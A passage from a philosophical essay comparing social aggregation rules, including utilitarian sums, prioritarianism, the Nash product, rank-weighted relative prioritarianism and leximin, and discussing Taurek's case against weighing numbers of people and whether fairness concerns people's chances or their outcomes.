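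Another of her objections, versions of which she credits to Broome and McCarthy, is about evidence. Suppose we judge that two moderately happy lives are better than one very happy life and one unhappy life. A prioritarian can explain this judgement by the shape of g, but a utilitarian can reply that going from unhappy to moderately happy adds more utility than going from moderately happy to very happy. We can't tell which explanation is right without a measure of utility that doesn't rely on our judgements about distribution. Prioritarians therefore need such a measure before they can use these judgements as evidence against summing utilities.

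### The Nash product

The Nash product multiplies utilities:

W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ, without changing the ranking. Since the logarithm rises more slowly as utility increases, the Nash product is a prioritarian rule as long as everyone's utility is positive. It is more averse to inequality than the sum of square roots. C still comes first, but D drops from second to third.

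Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, use a family of rules from the economist Hervé Moulin to connect the sum, the Nash product and leximin. A single number, α, sets the aversion to inequality. For any α other than 1, the rule adds up u^(1−α)/(1−α) across people. At α = 0 this is the sum, and at α = 1/2 it ranks options by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, the rule is the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. In our example, D comes first when α is below about 0.46, C comes first from there to about 8, and B comes first above that. The square-root rule and the Nash product therefore both favour C, though the square-root rule does so only narrowly.

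Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, defends the Nash product differently. He imagines choosing without knowing who you are. A utilitarian then maximises average expected utility, and an egalitarian maximises the lowest expected utility. Both must decide how to scale one person's utilities against another's, and Garrabrant admits that he has no method for doing so. The Nash product doesn't need one, because multiplying all of person 1's utilities by ten also multiplies every option's product by ten, so C stays first. With the same change, the option with the highest sum changes from D to A.

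He then shows that the two approaches can agree. Suppose we know everyone's zero point, we may use lotteries, and some option or lottery gives everyone more than zero. Then we can rescale people's utilities so that whatever maximises the Nash product is best by both the sum and maximin. Here is an example with Ann and Bob.

| Option | Utilities (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Product | Rescaled utilities | Rescaled sum |
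|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | **10** | 0 | 1.67, 0 | 1.67 |
| Y | 6, 3 | 9 | **18** | 1, 1 | **2** |
| Z | 0, 4 | 4 | 0 | 0, 1.33 | 1.33 |

On the original scale, the sum favours X. Maximin favours a lottery with a 4/7 chance of Y and a 3/7 chance of Z, which gives Ann and Bob each an expected utility of about 3.4. The Nash product favours Y. If we divide Ann's utilities by 6 and Bob's by 3, Y gives each of them exactly 1. On this scale, the sum and maximin both favour Y, maximin because no lottery gives both people more than 1.

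This works only because we chose the scale to fit the answer. If Ann's 6 really is twice as much well-being as Bob's 3, the rescaled numbers are wrong, and neither a utilitarian nor an egalitarian has any reason to use them. The defence is much stronger if nobody can compare Ann's utility with Bob's, which is the situation Garrabrant mainly has in mind. But then we can't say that Bob is worse off than Ann either, so the defence doesn't support giving priority to the worse off.

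The Nash product also depends heavily on the zero point. If we add 100 to everyone's utility in every option, D comes first with 3,645,000, ahead of C with 3,600,000. Every gap between people and between options stays the same, but the 15 points that persons 1 and 2 each lose in the move from C to D are now a much smaller proportion of what they have, so their losses count for less. The ranking by the sum of square roots changes in the same way, with D at 37.38 and C at 37.14.

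Raising the zero has the opposite effect. If it is at 47 on the original scale, the product is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 for B and 3 × 3 × 13 = 117 for C, so B beats C. D would score 7,632, because persons 1 and 2 are both below zero and multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one. Users of the rule therefore have to exclude options that leave anyone below zero. Depending on where we put the zero, the Nash product can favour B, C or D.

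The rule comes from bargaining theory, where each person's zero is what they would get if the parties failed to agree. Moore and colleagues don't consider this a demanding assumption, because most decisions have some status quo. But the status quo is a troubling starting point for a theory of equal concern. Suppose persons 1 and 2 have fallback positions of 0, while person 3 has one of 40. Measured as gains over these positions, the product is 50 × 50 × 20 = 50,000 for C and 35 × 35 × 60 = 73,500 for D. Person 3's higher fallback position moves the choice from C to D, the option that is best for person 3. Measuring gains this way also violates anonymity, unless people swap their fallback positions along with their utilities.

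A prioritarian can avoid depending on the zero by using an exponential function, g(u) = −e^(−cu), where c is a positive constant. Adding 100 to every utility then multiplies every term by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the unit now matters, because doubling everyone's utilities has the same effect as doubling c, which makes the rule more averse to inequality.

### Relative prioritarianism

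Buchak proposes to leave utilities as they are and change how much weight each person's utility gets. We order people from worst off to best off and compute

W = λ₁u₍₁₎ + λ₂u₍₂₎ + … + λₙu₍ₙ₎

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₙ₎ the highest, and the weights fall from λ₁ to λₙ. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, option C scores 3 × 50 + 2 × 50 + 1 × 60 = 310. B comes first with 312, D has 275 and A has 195. The rule satisfies the transfer principle because any utility transferred to a worse-off person goes to a position with a higher weight. Adding 100 to everyone's utility adds 600 to every option's score, so the choice of zero point doesn't affect the ranking. If Ann is the only person in the world, her weight is the same at every level of utility, so the stranger's reasons match her own.

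How much more weight the worse off should get is still open. In one family of rules that Blackorby and colleagues describe, the person in position i, counting from the best off, has a weight of i^δ − (i − 1)^δ. If δ is 1, everyone has the same weight and the rule is the sum. If δ is 2, the weights for three people are 5, 3 and 1 from worst off to best off, the same weights Buchak uses in her illustration. As δ grows, the rule approaches maximin. D comes first until δ is about 1.18, C comes first from there to about 1.46, and B comes first above that.

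Buchak calls her view relative prioritarianism, and she denies that it treats inequality as bad in itself. She compares a society to a chain. The weakest link determines the chain's strength, but each link is as strong as it would be on its own, and uneven links are not a separate defect. Similarly, she thinks that how good things are overall depends more on how the worse off are doing, while each person's good depends only on their own life. The comparison shows that the view is coherent, but it gives little reason to believe it. A chain depends on its weakest link because every link has to carry the load, whereas Buchak claims a conceptual connection between the goodness of a society and the lives of its worse-off members, and a utilitarian will deny that connection.

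Unequal weights may also look like unequal concern. Buchak replies that the rule satisfies anonymity, since the weights belong to positions that anyone could occupy. She thinks anonymity is the kind of equal treatment that matters. This answers the charge of favouritism, but it can't show that the rule expresses equal concern better than the sum does, because the sum is anonymous too.

Another objection is that absolute levels seem to matter. We appear to have more reason to help someone who is constantly hungry than someone who is comfortable, even if no one else is around. Buchak suspects that this intuition confuses resources with utility. A daily sandwich does far more good for a hungry person, so we should compare it with something that would do a comfortable person as much good, such as curing a minor ailment and drastically increasing their pay. Once the two benefits are equal, she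 finds it hard to maintain that the hungry person's benefit matters more. Readers who disagree could adopt what she calls hybrid prioritarianism, which applies rank weights to g(u) instead of u, but this brings back the problems with g.

The weights also ignore how far apart people's utilities are. Suppose person 1 has 50 and person 2 has 52. Under weights of 3 and 2, moving one unit from person 2 to person 1 raises the score by 1. It also raises the score by 1 if person 2 has 1,000. Under the square-root rule, the transfer raises the score about eighty times as much in the second case as in the first. Someone who cares about the worse off because of how badly their lives are going will probably find the square-root rule closer to their view.

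### Leximin

Leximin ranks the options B, C, D, A. Its main justification is a condition that the economist Peter Hammond proposed in 1976. Suppose one person is worse off than another under both of two options, and everyone else has the same utility in both. If the worse-off person does better under the first option and the better-off person does better under the second, Hammond's equity condition implies that the first is at least as good, regardless of the sizes of the gain and the loss.

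Hammond's condition is much stronger than the transfer principle. Starting from D (35, 35, 100), we can raise person 1 to 50 and lower person 3 to 60 to get (50, 35, 60). We can then raise person 2 to 50 and lower person 3 to 51 to get (50, 50, 51). By Hammond's condition, neither step makes things worse, although the first destroys 25 units of utility. Everyone has more in B (52, 52, 52) than in (50, 50, 51), so B is better than (50, 50, 51) by Pareto, and therefore better than D. Chains like this one explain why Hammond's condition, together with Pareto and anonymity, leads to leximin.

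The condition is attractive partly because it considers only who is worse off, not how large a gain is. But this is also why so many people reject leximin. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, consider a change that gives a million people 100 units each but imposes a trivial loss on the worst-off person. Under leximin, this change makes things worse. Leximin is also discontinuous. It ranks (50.001, 50.001, 50.001) above (50, 1,000, 1,000), and would do so however small the fraction above 50, but removing the fraction entirely reverses the order.

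Prioritarianism has the opposite problem. With square roots, lifting one person from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the total, and taking one unit from someone at 100 subtracts about 0.05. If the gain costs twenty such people one unit each, it makes things worse overall. We can shrink the loss as much as we like and the same thing happens, provided enough people share it. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that it is hard to avoid both problems. They show that no ranking satisfies all of these conditions:

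- An option is better if it is better for everyone.
- "Better than" never runs in a circle.
- Copying everyone in both options the same number of times doesn't change which is better.
- For any gain to a worst-off person, some loss is small enough that the gain outweighs it however many of the best off suffer it.
- Large enough gains to everyone else outweigh a small enough loss to one person.

Leximin violates the last condition, while the sum and prioritarianism violate the one before it. Rank weights can satisfy both conditions if each person's weight is double that of the next person up, because the worst-off person's weight is then greater than everyone else's combined. But this rule violates the condition about copying. With two people, it ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15. With two copies of each person, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66. It seems odd that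 the better way to share depends on how many copies of the same pair there are.

### People whom the choice leaves unaffected

The main formal argument for prioritarianism over relative prioritarianism appeals to separability, the requirement that the ranking of two options not depend on the utility of people the choice leaves unaffected. The argument relies on a theorem that goes back to a 1952 paper by Fleming. Blackorby and colleagues prove a version in which, if there are at least three people and the ranking is anonymous, separable, continuous and satisfies Pareto, it must order options by the sum g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ) for some continuous, increasing function g. Continuity here means that tiny changes in utility can't abruptly reverse a ranking.

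In outline, the proof first uses continuity to represent the ranking by a numerical score. Separability lets us rank outcomes for persons 1 and 2 without knowing about person 3, and outcomes for persons 2 and 3 without knowing about person 1. A theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman shows that when groups overlap in this way, the ranking can be represented by a sum of separate terms, one for each person. Pareto makes each term increase with that person's utility, and anonymity makes the function the same for everyone. The theorem needs three people because with only two, separability already follows from Pareto.

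None of these conditions favours the worse off. If g is a straight line, the rule is the sum, and if g curves upwards, the rule favours the better off. Adding the transfer principle excludes both and leaves prioritarianism. A utilitarian can also use the theorem. If the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, changing either of them for everyone shouldn't change the ranking. Changing the zero leaves the ranking the same only if g is a straight line or an exponential function, and with an exponential, changing the unit can change the ranking. That leaves only the sum, so a prioritarian must hold that the scale has a meaningful zero or unit.

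| Rule | First choice | Satisfies the transfer principle | Separable | Continuous | Same ranking if everyone has 100 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | D | Weak version only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of square roots | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash product (positive utilities) | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank weights 3, 2, 1 | B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

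Rank weights violate separability. Suppose that persons 1 and 2 can have either (40, 60) or (46, 50), and person 3 has the same utility either way. If person 3 has 100, the scores are 340 and 338, so the first option is better. If person 3 has 0, the scores are 140 and 142, so the second is better. When person 3 is best off, persons 1 and 2 have weights of 3 and 2, so person 2's extra 10 in the first option outweighs person 1's loss of 6. When person 3 is worst off, their weights are 2 and 1, so the loss outweighs the gain.

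This doesn't strictly violate individualism, because the ranking still depends only on people's utilities, and as long as every weight is positive, a gain for anyone still makes things better. But person 3 has nothing at stake, so it is hard to see how their good could be a reason for choosing either option. Parfit used a divided world, in which two groups don't know of each other's existence, to raise a similar problem. If person 3 lives across an ocean that nobody has crossed, it seems strange that persons 1 and 2 would need to know how person 3 is doing to tell which option is better.

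Buchak replies that we have to ask which group an option is better for. Person 3 makes no difference to which option is better for the group of persons 1 and 2. The answer may be different for all three, but person 3 belongs to that group, and their level determines how much the others' levels matter to the whole. She accepts that goodness is then always relative to a group, so we have to decide whose good to promote. She points out that we already face such decisions when something is good for our family but bad for our country.

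The reply answers the individualism charge, but it makes the choice of group very important. If the group includes everyone who has ever lived, which of two policies is better could depend on how well off people were in ancient Egypt. Blackorby and colleagues think it very natural to require that people whose lives are over make no difference. In a model with birth dates, they can use this weaker requirement instead of full separability.

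We could instead count only the people a choice affects, which is one of the views Buchak mentions. But then the rankings can be circular. Suppose the weights, from worst off to best off, are 3, 2 and 1 when a choice affects three people, and 2 and 1 when it affects two. Then (40, 60, 100) beats (41, 59, 98) by 340 to 339, and (41, 59, 98) beats (46, 50, 100) by 339 to 338. But person 3 gets 100 in both the first and last of these, so the choice between them affects only persons 1 and 2, and (46, 50) beats (40, 60) by 142 to 140.

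### Experiments on compromise

Philosophers usually test these rules against their own intuitions about a few cases. Moore and colleagues generated many cases and asked members of the public to judge them. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and picked the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals would shorten waiting times, cut travel times, lengthen lives or lower the cost of a visit.

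In one case, a proposal would save the three groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars per visit, and another would save each group 51 dollars. Maximising the sum favours the first (203 against 153), while maximising the product favours the second (132,651 against 10,201). The two rules disagreed in only 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios when every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, but about 17 per cent of the time when benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101.

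The main experiment used 18 scenarios of the first type in which the rules disagreed, with 216 responses in each of four conditions. Some participants saw bar charts whose area matched the sum, some saw three-dimensional boxes whose volume matched the product, some saw both, and some saw only numbers. In the three conditions with charts, 67 to 76 per cent of responses favoured the proposal with the highest Nash product, and 11 to 18 per cent favoured the one with the highest sum. With numbers alone, the figures were 54 and 17 per cent. Random guessing would select each proposal 33 per cent of the time.

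The participants were US adults recruited online, and only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying test on reading charts passed it. Even those who passed seem to have found the version without charts hard. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of responses in that version agreed with them, compared with 64 to 76 per cent in the other versions. The 54 per cent for the Nash product is therefore weaker evidence than the results with charts.

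Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash product with maximin, and with a sum minus a penalty for the gaps between groups. Participants preferred the Nash product to both. With three equal groups, subtracting the penalty is equivalent to weighting the groups by rank, with evenly spaced weights. A severe enough penalty makes the best-off group's weight negative, so gains to that group count against a proposal. Unsurprisingly, people rejected this. At two moderate settings, the penalised sum never favoured a different proposal from the Nash product in the scenarios tested. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the Nash product from a moderate version of relative prioritarianism.

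Choosing the equal split may not even count against adding up utilities, because the scenarios gave amounts of dollars, days, minutes and years, not utility. If utility rose with the square root of the dollars saved, total utility would be about 21.1 for savings of 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and about 21.4 if all three people saved 51 dollars. A participant who added utilities would then have chosen the equal split too.

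## The case against weighing numbers of people

Suppose we can save either one stranger or five others, and all six would gain equally from surviving. The sum, prioritarianism, leximin and majority rule all favour saving the five. Taurek denied that five deaths are a worse outcome than one, and he would toss a coin even if it were fifty lives against one. He thought a policy of saving the larger group shows no more equal concern than a policy of saving people with high IQs first. Those rules differ in how much weight they give each person's gain, whereas Taurek objected to adding different people's gains together at all.

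### Worse for whom?

Taurek imagines that the drug belongs to David, the one person who needs all of it to survive. If we told David that five deaths are worse than one, he might ask, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, and worse for David if he does. Taurek does not think the five deaths are also worse in some further sense that David should accept as a reason to give up his life. He argues that if David may keep the drug, anyone else who owned it could give it to David, unless they had a special obligation to the five.

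Taurek also argues that losses don't add up across people. If fifty people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine. Similarly, if five people die, none of them loses more than David would. In a fire, Taurek would save five objects rather than one if he valued them all equally, because together they are worth five times as much to him. But a person's death matters to him because of what that person loses, and no one suffers the combined loss.

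Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own. This permission is agent-relative, meaning it depends on who is acting, so it doesn't extend to a stranger who holds the drug. Taurek doesn't make this distinction, and he accepts that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. Parfit could think of nobody else who held the view that leads Taurek to accept this.

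Parfit defends adding suffering across people by starting with a single life. Someone might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, although she would never feel all fifty at once. Parfit argues that if we understand how the headaches add up to more suffering in her life, we also understand how they add up when fifty people have one each. This shows that the sum makes sense, but not that it matters morally. Anyone moved by the separateness of persons will say that the sum matters only within a single life.

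Parfit suggested a way to reject adding up people's harms in some cases without agreeing with Taurek. We could claim that the people whose suffering would make the outcome worse don't always have the most urgent claim to be helped. We might then spare one person agony rather than spare a million people a minor pain, and still save a million lives rather than one. But Parfit also thought that equality supports counting numbers, because if each person counts for one, more people count for more.

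### Breaking a tie

As we saw, Muñoz replies that majority rule and unanimity rule are both anonymous, but only majority rule is responsive. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that equality requires responsiveness as well as anonymity. Suppose Ann and Bob are in danger and we can save only one of them, so their claims balance. Then Cait joins Bob, and we can save either Ann or both Bob and Cait. If we were still free to save Ann, Cait's presence would make no difference to what we may do, and she could complain that we hadn't given her life the same significance as the others'. Kamm and Scanlon conclude that her claim must break the tie.

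However, nobody's claim makes a difference every time. If a rescue team can save one person in the north or fifty-one in the south, and it counts numbers, it will go south. It would still go south if one of the fifty-one had been in the north instead. That person's location doesn't change the decision, but nobody concludes that she counts for less. Kamm and Scanlon therefore need the narrower principle of responsiveness, which applies only to ties, and Muñoz sees no reason to think it follows from equality.

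His other example is a supermajority rule, under which an option wins only with two thirds of the vote. If three people prefer one option and two prefer the other, neither wins, even if one of the three changes sides. Yet each voter has the same power as any other. Unanimity rule also lets people turn a defeat into a tie, which majority rule often does not. An egalitarian would need a reason to care more about the power to break ties than about the power to make them.

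Even if Cait's presence must make a difference, we don't have to save the larger group outright. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, notes that a weighted lottery would be enough, since adding Cait could raise Bob's chance of being saved from one half to two thirds. Zhang adds that the tie-breaking complaint is equally strong against saving one person over two and against saving one over a billion, though most people think the second choice is far worse.

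### When only single complaints count

Scanlon's argument is part of his contractualism, the theory that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person it affects. On this theory, only the reasons that individuals have on their own behalf can make an act right or wrong, and a group has no complaint beyond those of its members. So we shouldn't let someone die to prevent minor headaches, however many there are, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as the dying person's.

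This kind of individualism differs from ex ante Pareto, which compares each person's prospects under one option with the same person's prospects under another and ranks the options only if nobody loses. Contractualism compares one person's complaint with another's, so it also applies when somebody has to lose. Ex ante Pareto is also compatible with adding people's utilities, since it is a premise of Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of those utilities.

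In an example of Taurek's, islanders who may need evacuating agree on a policy for their only ship before anyone knows where they will be. If there are six of them, and each is equally likely to be the one cut off from the other five, saving the larger group gives everyone a 5/6 chance of survival, while a coin toss gives everyone 1/2. Saving the larger group is then better for all six, and so better by ex ante Pareto, and Taurek has no objection to it. But if a minority always lives in the south and the northerners alone could fill the ship, saving the larger group gives the southerners no chance. It is then not better by ex ante Pareto, and Taurek denies that it shows equal concern.

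Refusing to count numbers doesn't automatically protect the worse off. If we measure complaints only by the size of a loss, D (35, 35, 100) beats B (52, 52, 52). Persons 1 and 2 can each complain about losing 17 under D, but person 3 has the largest complaint, a loss of 48 under B. D would still win if a thousand people each lost 17, whereas adding up utilities would favor B once three people did. Contractualists can avoid this result by giving more weight to the complaints of people who would be badly off, or by allowing complaints about disrespect and unfairness.

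Comparing the largest complaints may not produce a ranking. Suppose three options give three people utilities of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1). In moving from the first option to the second, person 3 loses three units and nobody gains more than two, so the first beats the second. For the same reason, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. A theory about what we may do can permit all three options when all are available, but an aggregation rule that has to rank them needs more than these comparisons.

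### Zhang's argument from equal consideration

In the choice between saving Ann and saving both Bob and Cait, each person has the same complaint about being left to die. Contractualism therefore seems to imply that we should flip a coin, as Taurek proposed. Zhang tries to avoid this by separating our reasons for adopting a principle from what we consider when applying it. On this view, only individuals' reasons can justify the principle, but each person may have her own reason to want a principle that counts numbers.

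Bob's reason is a demand for equal consideration, which Zhang develops as follows:

1. If we save Ann, we treat her life as important enough to justify giving up two others.
2. Bob's life is equally important, so we should treat it as justifying the same sacrifice.
3. Saving Bob requires giving up only one life, Ann's, because Cait survives with him. We therefore have a stronger reason to save Bob than to save Ann.
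4. By saving Ann anyway, we undervalue Bob's life, and he can complain about that on his own behalf. So can Cait.

Bob's complaint gets stronger as his group grows, because we would be giving up more and more lives for Ann while refusing to give up one for him. The argument also covers unequal harms. If we let enough people become paraplegic to save one life, we give each of their interests less than its proportionate weight.

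Headaches are different, according to Zhang, because an interest in avoiding a headache gives us no reason at all when it conflicts with saving a life. He compares this interest to the wish for a rare stamp, which may be a reason to take out a loan but not to hasten the death of an uncle who will leave you money. So the headaches don't count towards the total.

Muñoz objects that the argument assumes that two deaths are worse than one, which Taurek denies. Step 3 fails without this assumption. The argument is more useful to a contractualist who already thinks more deaths are worse and wants to explain how saving the smaller group wrongs each person in the larger one.

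It also leads to partial aggregation, on which numbers count in some conflicts and not in others. The philosopher Joe Horton raised a problem for such views. Suppose minor harms count against moderate harms, and moderate harms against major ones, but minor harms don't count against major ones. If one person faces a major harm and a million others face minor harms, we should then help the one. Now suppose each side also includes fifteen people facing moderate harms. Assume also that fifteen moderate harms outweigh one major harm, and that a million minor harms outweigh fifteen moderate ones.

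On Zhang's version of partial aggregation, the million minor harms now cancel the fifteen moderate harms on the other side. That leaves one major harm against fifteen moderate ones, so we should help the second group. Adding the same harms to both sides has reversed the decision, which could never happen if we summed the harms on each side. Zhang defends the reversal by arguing that the million people's claims don't count against a major harm alone but do count against the moderate harms. This defense is consistent, but it means that people with exactly matching claims on the two sides can determine which side we help.

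Partial aggregation also needs a threshold for when a smaller harm counts. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposes that a claim counts against a stronger one if the person who has it would be allowed to put herself first. Brown (2022), in *Aggregation and self-sacrifice*, objects that this creates a spurious link between egoism and aggregation, because more claims count the more freely we allow people to favour themselves. Zhang objects that someone who has promised to give up both arms to save another person's life is not allowed to put herself first, but a bystander should still take the loss of her arms into account.

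### Counting without adding

Another argument for saving the many never compares one group's total with another's. Kamm made it well known, and Gustafsson later extended it. We can save only Ann, only Bob, or both Bob and Cait. If survival is worth 100 and death 0, it runs as follows:

1. Saving only Ann (100, 0, 0) is as good as saving only Bob (0, 100, 0), because the same levels have merely changed hands. This is the Principle of Impartiality.
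2. Saving Bob and Cait (0, 100, 100) is better than saving only Bob, because it is better for Cait and worse for nobody. This is Pareto.
3. Anything better than one of two equally good options is better than the other. So saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Ann.

The first step matches one person's loss with another's equal gain, and the second compares Cait's position with her own alternative. So someone who objects only to adding up claims has no reason to reject either step.

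The argument extends to unequal benefits if we add the premise that whether two options are equally good depends only on how much each person would gain or lose by moving from one to the other. For example, the choice might be between giving 60 to person 1 and giving 40 each to persons 2 and 3. By impartiality, (30, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 30, 0). Moving from the second to the first gives person 1 an extra 30 and takes 30 from person 2. Moving from (30, 30, 0) to (60, 0, 0) makes the same changes, so those two options are also equally good. By impartiality again, (30, 30, 0) is as good as (0, 30, 30), and (0, 40, 40) is better than that by Pareto. So giving 40 each to two people is better than giving 60 to one.

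Applied generally, this method gives the utilitarian ranking for any finite group of fixed size and, unlike Harsanyi's argument, doesn't rely on risk. Prioritarians will reject the extra premise because they think (30, 30, 0) is better than (60, 0, 0). But they accept the original three steps, which are enough to challenge Taurek's view.

### What Taurek's followers must reject

Taurek noticed that overlapping groups like these might be a problem for him, and set them aside in a footnote. His followers can hardly reject the second step, because saving only Bob would let Cait die without helping anyone. They could reject the third step by saying that saving Ann ties both with saving Bob and with saving Bob and Cait. But then transitivity fails, because saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob.

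Muñoz recommends rejecting the first step. He suggests that Ann's and Bob's deaths are "on a par": neither is worse, but they are bad in different ways, so we can't substitute one for the other. Adding Cait to Bob's side can then improve it without making it better than Ann's. This reply is still impartial, because being on a par favours neither person. It isn't ad hoc either, since Kamm and Parfit also doubt that different people's lives are interchangeable.

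Parity still allows some comparisons. Saving one stranger's finger may be on a par with saving another's, while saving a third stranger's life is better than either. But if parity only sometimes allows substitution, Taurek's followers still have to explain why adding a second life to one side never makes saving that side better.

Defenders of Taurek's view also have to give up completeness, because they hold that saving only Ann is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as saving only Bob. This exposes them to a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that leaves someone worse off. Suppose a rescuer is about to save Bob and Cait when she gets the chance to save only Ann instead. On Taurek's view she may switch. If she can then save only Bob instead, she may switch again. Through two permissible choices, she ends up saving only Bob when she could have saved both Bob and Cait.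 She could refuse to accept anything worse than an option she has already given up, but then whether she may save Bob rather than Ann depends on her earlier choices. Muñoz cites Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for complete rankings, and adds that they also count against most of Taurek's opponents, whose theories have gaps in their rankings or violate transitivity in other cases.

A more practical problem is that the ranking leaves most options uncompared. If gains to others can never outweigh one person's loss, none of options A, B, C and D is better than any other, since moving between them always makes somebody worse off. In a group of a thousand people, almost every choice will leave someone worse off than the alternative would, so almost every pair will be unranked. Somebody still has to choose, and flipping a coin, as Taurek suggests, gives people equal chances but doesn't determine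 which outcome is better.

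## Whether fairness concerns people's chances or their outcomes

A fair coin toss gives people equal chances, but it can leave them with very unequal outcomes. If we add up expected utilities, this inequality doesn't affect the total. If we want to favour the worse off, we have to decide whether to apply our rule to people's prospects before the toss or to their outcomes after it, and the two methods can give opposite answers.

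### One toss, two answers

Suppose Ann and Bob can either have a utility of 0.45 each for certain or toss a fair coin that gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. The toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so it is the better prospect for both and, by ex ante Pareto, better overall.

An ex ante evaluation calculates each person's expected utility and then combines these expected utilities. An ex post ("afterwards") evaluation combines people's utilities within each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. The order can change the result for the square-root rule and the Nash product, but not for the sum.

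| Option | Sum | Square roots, ex post | Square roots, ex ante | Product, ex post | Product, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair toss | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.45 each | 0.9 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Ann wins for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Applied ex post, both rules rank giving each person 0.45 above the toss, although the toss is better for both Ann and Bob. This violates ex ante Pareto. Applied ex ante, both rules favour the toss, but they also rank it above a guaranteed win for either person. This violates independence. As we saw with the fruit, independence implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either.

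Other rules face the same choice. Under each rule, we can look for the equal level that is as good as one person having 1 and the other 0. Under the square-root rule this level is 0.25, because two people at 0.25 also score 1. Under the Nash product and maximin it is 0. If independence holds, the toss is as good as both people having that equal level, since each of its outcomes is. But if ex ante Pareto holds, the toss is better than any equal level below 0.5. So if a rule's equal level is below 0.5, the two conditions give opposite rankings of the toss and any guaranteed equal amount between that level and 0.5. A rule that favours inequality has an equal level above 0.5 and faces the same conflict in reverse. We can repeat the argument with any two utilities in place of 0 and 1, and only the sum always avoids the conflict, which is a small-scale version of Harsanyi's theorem.

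The alternative to the toss doesn't have to give people equal utilities, or even be certain. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, one coin toss decides which of Ann and Bob gets a utility of 81 and which gets 9, and another decides who gets 64 and who gets 25. Each person's expected utility is 45 from the first toss and 44.5 from the second. But the square roots of their utilities add up to 12 however the first coin lands, and to 13 however the second lands.

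Egalitarians can also disagree with each other when the Pareto principle doesn't rank the options. Suppose Ann can have 3 and Bob 1 for certain, or they can toss a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 2, but it is sure to leave a wider gap between them than the certain option.

### Diamond's objection

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) accepted the violation of independence as the fair result. He compared a toss like Ann and Bob's with giving one person the 1 outright. The expected sum is the same either way, so for Harsanyi the two are equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the other person a "fair shake", and he concluded that the overall ranking shouldn't have to satisfy expected utility theory. Mongin and Pivato mention a similar example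 from the economist Mark Machina. A mother with one present and two children doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather draw lots than choose.

Harsanyi replied that a social observer should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that this begs the question, because Diamond's example is meant to test whether independence is one of those standards. Sen had also pointed out that the objection relies on comparing Ann's level of utility with Bob's, whereas adding utilities requires comparing only gains and losses.

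Harsanyi also replied that a "great lottery of life" had settled who would be Ann and who would be Bob before either option arose. If each had an equal chance of being the favoured person, then giving Ann the 1 outright was also the result of a fair lottery.

This reply treats chances of being someone as equivalent to chances of getting something, but *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes them. Its impartial observer faces an identity lottery, which decides who she will be, and an outcome lottery, which decides what happens to that person. If Ann wins for certain and the observer is equally likely to be Ann or Bob, the identity lottery gives her a half chance of a utility of 1. If she knows she will be Bob and a fair toss decides who wins, the outcome lottery gives her the same chance. An observer who must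 be indifferent between the two kinds of lottery has to ignore fairness and becomes a utilitarian. An observer who prefers outcome lotteries applies something like the square-root rule to people's expected utilities, and so favours the toss.

Diamond's view also seems to require tossing the coin endlessly. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, Bob has no chance left, so the original reason for tossing a coin is now a reason to toss again. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, notes that several writers have raised this problem, and that the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answered it by letting a decision depend on the past. On their view, nobody owes Bob another chance because he has already had a fair one. This answer is reasonable, but it means we can't rank the remaining options without knowing how people came to face them.

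### Broome's reply

Broome suggests a way to agree with Diamond about the toss without giving up independence. If we think it matters whether Bob had a chance, we should include this in the description of the outcome. "Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 0 without Bob ever having a chance". The toss never leads to the second outcome, so it is no longer a mixture of the two certain wins, and independence no longer implies that it is exactly as good as they are.

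If unfair treatment lowers Bob's utility, even a utilitarian can prefer the toss. Suppose that never having had a chance lowers it by 0.1. Giving Ann the 1 outright then produces a total of 0.9, while the toss still produces 1. This fits individualism well, because the unfairness counts only as something bad for Bob.

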